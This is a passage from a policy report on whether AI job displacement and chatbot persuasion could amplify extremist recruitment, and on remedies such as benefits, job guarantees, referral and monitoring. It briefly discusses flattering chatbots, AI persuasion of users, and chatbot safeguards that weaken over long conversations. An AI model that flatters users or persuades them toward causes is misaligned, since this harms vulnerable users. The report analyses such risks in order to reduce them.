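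Job loss and AI amplify each other this strongly only when listeners and time for conversations are about equally scarce. A group with 100 listeners and time for 500 conversations gains from layoffs, which supply more listeners, but not from AI, which supplies more conversations. A group with 500 listeners and time for 100 conversations gains from AI but not from layoffs. If each new member needs a trusted friend inside the group to bring them in, and the group has only ten such friends, neither layoffs nor AI will add much.

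Experts on AI persuasion mostly think it is hard to find people who will listen. Hackenburg and colleagues tested eight strategies for getting people to sign petitions, and all of them raised signatures, by 16 to 24 percentage points. Since the choice of strategy made so little difference, they suggest that the main obstacle is getting people to engage with the AI. Velez and colleagues reached a similar view after their chatbot brought up basic income naturally in only about 3.4% of conversations.

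Displacement could ease this shortage by giving people a reason to raise the subject themselves. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, everyday matters of money and work made up 4.5% of conversations and economic problems another 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for immigration. Someone who has just lost a job presumably talks about work more. But extra openings did not change more minds in that experiment, so they may matter little unless the person wants a real argument about the subject.

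The argument that recruiters' time is scarce rests on how easily AI can hold conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that AI can already outdo champion debaters by text, and the petition effects that Hackenburg and colleagues found are comparable to those of face-to-face canvassing. But nobody has shown that extremist groups have many willing people waiting for a reply. The nearest evidence is Bueno de Mesquita's argument that violent groups turn volunteers away. If he is right, these groups are short of suitable people, and using AI to talk to thousands more would mostly bring them applicants they would reject.

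AI may be better at mobilizing people who already sympathize with a cause. In the American election experiment, talking with a chatbot raised the stated likelihood of voting by two to three points on a 100-point scale among supporters of the candidate it argued for, and had no significant effect among the other side's supporters. The extra petition signatures also came mostly from existing supporters. These results favor the version of the arithmetic that gave 30 cases rather than 60, in which AI affects only people already in contact with a group.

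Of the possible limits on recruitment, trusted human contact has the best historical support, notably from the German clubs where the Nazi party found members. If it is the limit, losing a job could even make recruitment harder by reducing a person's contacts. Chatbots may supply some of the missing trust. In an Elon University survey of AI users, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, but 59% would rather talk with friends and family, and only 11% would rather talk with AI.

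This evidence suggests that groups are shorter of willing people and trusted contacts than of recruiters' time, so layoffs would matter more to most groups than better software. However, the evidence about willing people comes from ordinary politics, and the argument applies only to groups that recruit. Lone attacks are probably limited by how few people are ready to hurt others, and no study has measured whether job loss or a chatbot's approval affects that readiness.

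### The experiment nobody has run

A good test would combine a real loss of work with a randomly assigned conversation. Researchers can't lay people off at random, so they would have to compare people who had recently lost jobs in closures or mass layoffs with similar people who had kept theirs. Surveys can catch such losses as they happen. *Crises and Political Polarization* (2022) followed the same people through 2020 and found that those who lost at least a fifth of their household income became more supportive of most kinds of government intervention. They were also more likely to lose confidence in institutions, especially in the United States.

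The researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of three conversations by text:

- an AI model argues for a cause;
- a trained person argues for the same cause;
- an AI model talks about something neutral.

The human arguer serves as a comparison because displaced workers might be easier for anyone to persuade. If so, AI would still matter because it is cheap to use, but the workers' vulnerability would not be specific to AI.

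The cause has to be lawful, and petitions like those Hackenburg and colleagues used would work. Two would be best, one about work and one about something unrelated, such as animal welfare. A laid-off worker has an obvious interest in a petition for retraining money, so her signature wouldn't show that she had become easier to persuade. The researchers should also measure something that takes more effort than signing, such as attending a meeting, and record how long ago each person lost the job. If Marienthal is a guide, people who lost work last month will react differently from people who lost it two years ago.

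The number that matters is AI's effect on displaced people minus its effect on everyone else, and estimating it takes a very large sample. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023):

1. To measure the main effect, researchers compare the half of the sample that got the persuasive conversation with the half that didn't.
2. To measure the interaction, they make that comparison twice, once among displaced people and once among the rest. Each comparison uses only half of the sample, which doubles its variance.
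3. They then subtract one result from the other, and subtracting two uncertain numbers doubles the variance again. The variance is now four times as large, so the standard error is twice as large.
4. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error.
5. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so making up a factor of four takes 4 × 4 = 16 times as many people.

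*Interaction analyses* (2019) gives a multiplier of only four for an interaction half the size of the main effect, because it expresses both effects as correlations. In a balanced experiment, a gap between groups half as large as the main effect is only a quarter as large when expressed as a correlation, and for that case both sources give a multiplier of 16. *Interaction analyses* adds that small samples tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, so a striking interaction from a few hundred people deserves suspicion.

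The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations. By the usual formula, a study needs about 240 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large. If displaced people moved 0.45 and everyone else 0.27, the interaction would be 0.18, half the size of the average effect. Detecting it with the same probability would take about 3,900 people, half of them displaced. If only one participant in twenty had lost a job, as might happen in an ordinary survey, it would take about 20,000.

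One persuasion experiment has already reached that size, with 76,977 participants. Asking about recent job loss in the next study of that scale would give a first answer, at little extra expense, on whether job loss and AI influence multiply each other's effects on opinions. This would be a weaker test than the full design, because people who have lost jobs differ from others in many ways, but it would be better than anything available now.

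No such study can use violence as its outcome, because that would be unethical and violence is far too rare. With the invented risks in the table, where the interaction adds 5 cases per million, an experiment would need about 94 million people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Counting attacks across the whole country wouldn't help much either. The expected number is 50 if the two effects add and 60 if they multiply, but chance alone would typically move a count of 50 by about seven in either direction, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart. Researchers therefore have to measure more common steps, such as signing, giving money or joining, and assume that the same pattern holds for violence. McCauley and Moskalenko's distinction between opinion and action gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

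## What lowers the risk at each link

A measure can interrupt the chain from displacement to violence at any link, so governments and AI companies can act without knowing whether job loss and AI influence multiply each other's effects. If half as many displaced people went looking for a new group, roughly half as many should reach the later links. But researchers have mostly tested how such measures affect votes, earnings or well-being, and seldom how they affect extremism.

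### Money for people who lose their work

The longest American test of compensation is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered income support and retraining to workers displaced by imports. Margalit (2011), in *Costly Jobs*, compared applications to the program, covering about 2.1 million workers, with presidential votes in each county. Local job losses from foreign competition, especially offshoring, reduced George W. Bush's support in 2004 more than other job losses did. *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), a summary from Cambridge University, puts the loss at about 180,000 votes, or one for every 7.1 jobs. Bush lost less support where the government had approved more of the affected workers for help.

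Approval was not random, however, and places with strong unions may have won more approvals and voted differently anyway. Balcazar and Lee (2025) have a better design, because the program assigned applications to officials almost at random and some officials were slower than others. Votes and attitudes shifted against international integration in communities where a slow official delayed the help.

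Compensation can also hurt incumbents politically. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, found this effect in regions where imports had done little damage. Their explanation is that voters there learned from the payments that trade was eliminating jobs.

A special benefit for people displaced by AI could have the same side effect, since many voters don't know whether AI has eliminated jobs near them. It would also miss the young people who have suffered most so far, because graduates who were never hired can't report a layoff. Ordinary unemployment benefits avoid the first problem, but many countries pay them only to people who have already worked. Equitable Growth (2026) concludes from the trade program that help for workers displaced by AI should match the scale of the losses, arrive quickly and let workers choose their own path. Speed matters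 more if people are most open to a new group soon after a layoff.

In Western Europe, unemployed people are less likely to vote for the far right where benefits are more generous. In estimates from surveys in 14 countries between 2002 and 2016, an unemployed person had almost a 25% chance of voting for the far right where benefits were lowest, compared with less than 15% for someone in work. Where benefits were highest, the difference disappeared. But countries with generous benefits differ from the others in many ways, including how their parties compete, so the benefits may not be the cause.

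*Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) reports less encouraging results from 20 pooled rounds of an international survey. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for both the mainstream left and right-wing populists. Compensation made little difference, and where it did, it was associated with more populist voting on both the left and the right.

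The two results may describe different people. Unemployment benefits go to people who have lost their jobs, but most of Gingrich's exposed workers still had theirs, as did the routine workers Kurer found moving toward the populist right. Benefits they don't receive may do little to ease their fear of losing social standing.

Cutting benefits may do more harm than raising them does good. The economist Thiemo Fetzer estimated in *Did austerity cause Brexit?* that British welfare cuts after 2010 added between 3.5 and 11.9 percentage points to the vote of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union. He calculated that without the cuts, support for leaving in the 2016 referendum, which Leave won by 3.8 points, could have been at least six points lower. People also moved toward UKIP after their own benefits were cut, which is stronger evidence than a comparison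 of places.

The Independent's *Brexit wasn't caused by austerity, and here's the proof* argues instead that UKIP began campaigning harder where sympathetic voters already lived, and that the press gave it more attention. It also points out that people affected by the cuts were 7% more likely to favor Brexit but made up about a tenth of the population. If that means seven percentage points, the direct effect was 0.7 points nationwide, well short of the 1.9% of voters who would have had to switch sides to change the result. Fetzer's larger estimate therefore holds only if the cuts also influenced people who lost nothing themselves. That is possible, since the trade studies found that people react to the decline of their town.

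Another objection is that UKIP did best in 2014 among voters who thought the cuts had not gone far enough. Fetzer answers his critics in LSE's *Debunking myths on links between austerity and Brexit* (2019) and still attributes 6 to 11 points of the Leave vote to protest against austerity. It is more believable that austerity raised the Leave vote than that it raised it by this much.

### Work for former fighters

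The best evidence that work can draw people away from armed groups comes from Liberia. Blattman and Annan (2016), in *Can Employment Reduce Lawlessness and Rebellion?*, studied former fighters who were mining illegally or occupying rubber plantations. They randomly offered some of the men farm training, counseling, and start-up tools and supplies. Fourteen months after the program ended, men who had accepted were farming more and earning more from it. They were also spending roughly a fifth fewer hours on illicit work, though most had not given it up.

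The men also showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a war across the border. The largest reductions were among men who had not received their supplies and expected a cash payment later instead. Training without supplies seemed to achieve little.

These results fit Becker's account of crime. They also suggest that the prospect of a future payment restrains people, as a steady job might, because they don't want to lose it. A program in a rich country might therefore work better if it offered continuing help, with something to look forward to, rather than a short course.

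The comparison has limits because these men could earn money from mining and war, whereas most extremist groups in rich countries pay nothing. The results also rely largely on the men's own reports of illegal activities. Even so, this is one of the few randomized trials with an outcome close to joining an armed group.

### Restoring a place in society

Money does not replace the other things that Jahoda thought a job provides. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review from the AI company Google DeepMind, compares people who live without ordinary jobs, such as retirees, lottery winners and the unemployed. When unemployed people reach retirement age, their well-being can improve even though their income and daily routine stay the same. A possible explanation is that society no longer expects them to work. If so, part of the damage comes from the label "unemployed",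 and larger payments would not remove that part.

Chan and colleagues recommend volunteering, civic roles or state-provided jobs as substitutes. Volunteering helps many retirees, but unlike displaced workers, they usually chose to stop working. The Gulf states, where governments have employed much of the national workforce, show that public jobs can sustain well-being. But people with these jobs become dependent on the state and reluctant to take lower-paid private jobs.

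The most direct test of whether a job restores standing took place in Marienthal. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service ran a voluntary program that guaranteed a job to every resident of the municipality who had been out of work for at least nine months. Kasy and Lehner (*Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, 2025) helped design the experiment. They matched the first 62 participants in pairs and randomly chose which member of each pair would start four months earlier.

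The table shows results from February 2021, when the first group was working and the second was about to start. The last column covers similar unemployed people in nearby towns. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Outcome | In a guaranteed job | About to start | Other towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of work, including income, activity and recognition | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Well-being | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
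| Social status | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Having a job made people feel more recognized by others. On that part of the first measure, the working group scored 0.75 and the waiting group, who were about to start, scored 0.62. Working did not raise people's social status above that of the waiting group, but both groups placed themselves higher than the unemployed in other towns, and that gap in status was still 0.13 a year later.

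Kasy and Lehner think the prospect of a job had already raised people's status. This would mirror the studies in which the threat of job loss alone lowers it. A simpler possibility is that the two groups of respondents differed, since only about a third of the people surveyed in other towns responded, compared with about three-quarters in Marienthal. The groups had similar backgrounds, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

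The program raised monthly spending per person by 28%, from €850 to €1,092. Through the end of 2022, the extra cost was about the same as participants' extra income. Unemployment among people who were not yet eligible did not rise, so the guaranteed jobs do not seem to have displaced others.

Kasy and Lehner did not measure political views or hostility to other groups, which is the main gap for this report. They did measure trust and altruism, and neither changed significantly. The scheme was not designed for young graduates, and its nine-month wait may be too long if the first months after a layoff are the riskiest.

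The evidence on retraining mostly concerns earnings. The economist Benjamin Hyman found that American workers approved by more lenient officials for Trade Adjustment Assistance earned about $50,000 more over ten years than similar workers who were turned down, though the yearly gain had faded by the end. This finding does not show whether retrained workers feel respected in their new jobs.

Joining a union may reduce racial resentment. Paul Frymer and Jacob Grumbach found in 2021 that white American workers who joined a union became less resentful toward Black Americans. Unions bargain for a racially mixed workforce, so they have a practical reason to discourage such resentment. But the workers who joined may already have been growing less resentful, and a union that drops its members when they lose their jobs can't help them afterwards.

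Local clubs are a less certain remedy. They give people somewhere to belong, but so did the German clubs where the Nazi party found members. A city has good reasons to fund a football club for unemployed young men, but it can't assume the club will keep extremists out.

### Safer chatbots and honest accounts

At the fourth link, developers can change how a chatbot responds to a grievance. Experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that telling it to be accurate helps, and tests by Dukić and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's design matters a great deal. Neither study measured whether safer replies prevent radicalization, and an extremist group that runs its own model can leave out these safeguards.

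Less flattering chatbots would probably help too, even though people enjoy them less. But a chatbot shouldn't challenge everything a user says. A dismissed worker who wants help with a complaint against her employer needs it to take the complaint seriously.

Much safety testing also concentrates on single requests for obviously dangerous material. Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026), in *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors*, published by the research network VOX-Pol, argue that this misses most of how extremists use AI. Their recommendations include:

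- testing models separately for different kinds of extremism, because jihadists, the far right, incels and nihilistic groups use the same tools differently;
- publishing what those tests cover and find;
- setting up regular channels through which AI companies and social media platforms share warning signs, with contributions from researchers and people who work in prevention.

Some of these channels exist, including one that GIFCT, an industry group against terrorism, started in early 2026. But Czerwinsky and Macdonald acknowledge that the niche websites where some of the harm is concentrated are unlikely to join. Their proposals are sensible but untested, and sharing warning signs between companies can spread mistaken suspicion about a user.

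*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes a test of chatbots in long conversations, where safeguards tend to weaken. An AI model plays a person at risk, the chatbot being tested replies, and experts who work with people leaving extremism check the scenarios and scoring. Windeler and Rice planned to publish results in 2026. The test should help developers compare chatbots, but a simulated user can't show what a real one would do next.

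Requiring AI accounts to identify themselves imposes little burden, and California has required it since 2019 for bots that try to influence a vote or a purchase. Labels may do little to reduce persuasion, since chatbots influenced people in the experiments whether or not they knew they were talking with AI. They would be more useful against swarms, whose influence depends on people mistaking the accounts for many real people. But a group that runs a swarm has no reason to obey the rule, so platforms would have to find the accounts themselves.

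### Referral and the surveillance of private conversations

Several chatbots already offer a crisis line when a user talks about suicide. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that provides this service to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, is working on a version for people who show signs of violent extremism, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). The tool would direct them to support from both people and a chatbot. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Companies Gear To Tackle Extremism With An Intervention Tool* reports that the aim is to engage with users instead of relying only on bans, and that ThroughLine works with about 1,600 helplines.

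The Tumbler Ridge shooting shows the weakness of a ban, since the attacker opened another account. Windeler and Rice write that OpenAI did not contact the local police although its safety team had recommended it. The Canadian government then threatened to intervene. Nobody has tested whether a referral would work better, and someone who distrusts institutions may well ignore it. But a user can ignore a referral without consequence, so a mistaken one is far less harmful than a mistaken police report.

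Detecting such users requires software to read private conversations. A contributor to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, argues that in nearly every recent case existing counterterrorism monitoring could not detect the attacker's use of AI. However, closing this gap would produce a large number of false alarms.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 2 million displaced people and 40 of them will turn to violence. A system that flags 90% of those 40 and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 36 future attackers and about 20,000 harmless people. Police would have to investigate more than 550 people for each one who posed a danger. A real system would probably do worse, because it would have few past attackers to learn from.

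Millar (2026) writes in *The Challenge and the Potential Promise of AI* that software could flag grievance, isolation and a search for belonging so that prevention workers can step in early. These are also ordinary reactions to losing a job, so the software would wrongly flag unemployed people more often than others. Millar supports using AI for prevention but warns that governments can turn such systems on political dissent and minorities, as they have done with other counterterrorism powers. An unemployed critic of AI companies could therefore be flagged on both grounds. Veilleux-Lepage has warned that treating critics as extremists may drive some of them out of lawful politics.

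A narrower rule, like the one the Counter Extremism Project suggests for analysts, would apply only to preparations for an attack, whatever the person's job or opinions. It would miss people whose grievances are only beginning to harden. It would also need an outside check, because companies face public anger for failing to report an attack but almost none for reporting a harmless user. Users should know the rule in advance, although some, including people who need help, will then stop confiding in the chatbot.

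### Programs for people leaving extremist groups

Prevention workers also try to help people who have already reached the last link. In one of the better evaluations, David Webber, Arie Kruglanski and colleagues studied detained members of the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that Sri Lanka's government defeated in 2009. Over a year, detainees in a full program, which included education and job training, became less extreme than those in a minimal one. They also felt less insignificant, as Kruglanski's theory predicts. But the researchers did not assign detainees to the programs at random, the war was over, and detainees had good reason to tell interviewers that they had changed.

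*Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes Aldous, a chatbot made available in 2025 to 52 people in Indonesia and the Philippines who had belonged to Islamic State or one of two Southeast Asian jihadist groups. After three months, 61% had a lower risk rating and none had a higher one. These figures come from the company that makes Aldous and have no comparison group, and Aldous itself generates risk assessments for the staff. Although users knew that program administrators could see everything they wrote, 80% chose to talk to it. Some may have wanted companionship, while others may have seen a chance to look reformed.

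The French organization CAPRI uses a chatbot for a more limited purpose, to direct worried families and others to professionals. The benefit and the risks are both small. The chatbot keeps conversations anonymous and has about 50 users a month, of whom roughly ten need help.

Reoffending is too rare to show whether a small program works. Champion cites a study of 629 people convicted of terrorism offenses in the United States, of whom 20 reoffended, none with a terrorism offense. To detect a fall in reoffending from 3% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 3,000 people, nearly sixty times as many as Aldous had.

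### Measures worth having anyway

Chan and colleagues report that involuntary job loss damages mental and physical health and raises mortality, and that lost income explains only part of the harm. Quick and adequate unemployment benefits are therefore worth paying for even if they never prevent an attack. The Marienthal results are good grounds for offering a job guarantee to people who have been out of work for a long time. The case is weaker for young graduates, who might gain more from help finding a first job in their field.

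Making chatbots more accurate and less flattering is also worthwhile because false beliefs about health and quarrels that nobody tries to mend harm far more people than terrorism does. Referring people in crisis to helplines is worthwhile for a similar reason, as long as the helplines have enough trained staff to answer. Programs for former extremists can be judged partly as help for released prisoners, since most of the later convictions Champion describes are for ordinary crimes.

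Scanning private conversations for signs of grievance has no comparable side benefit, so only the attacks it might prevent could justify it. Governments should not require it until someone shows that it can find future attackers among thousands of unhappy people.
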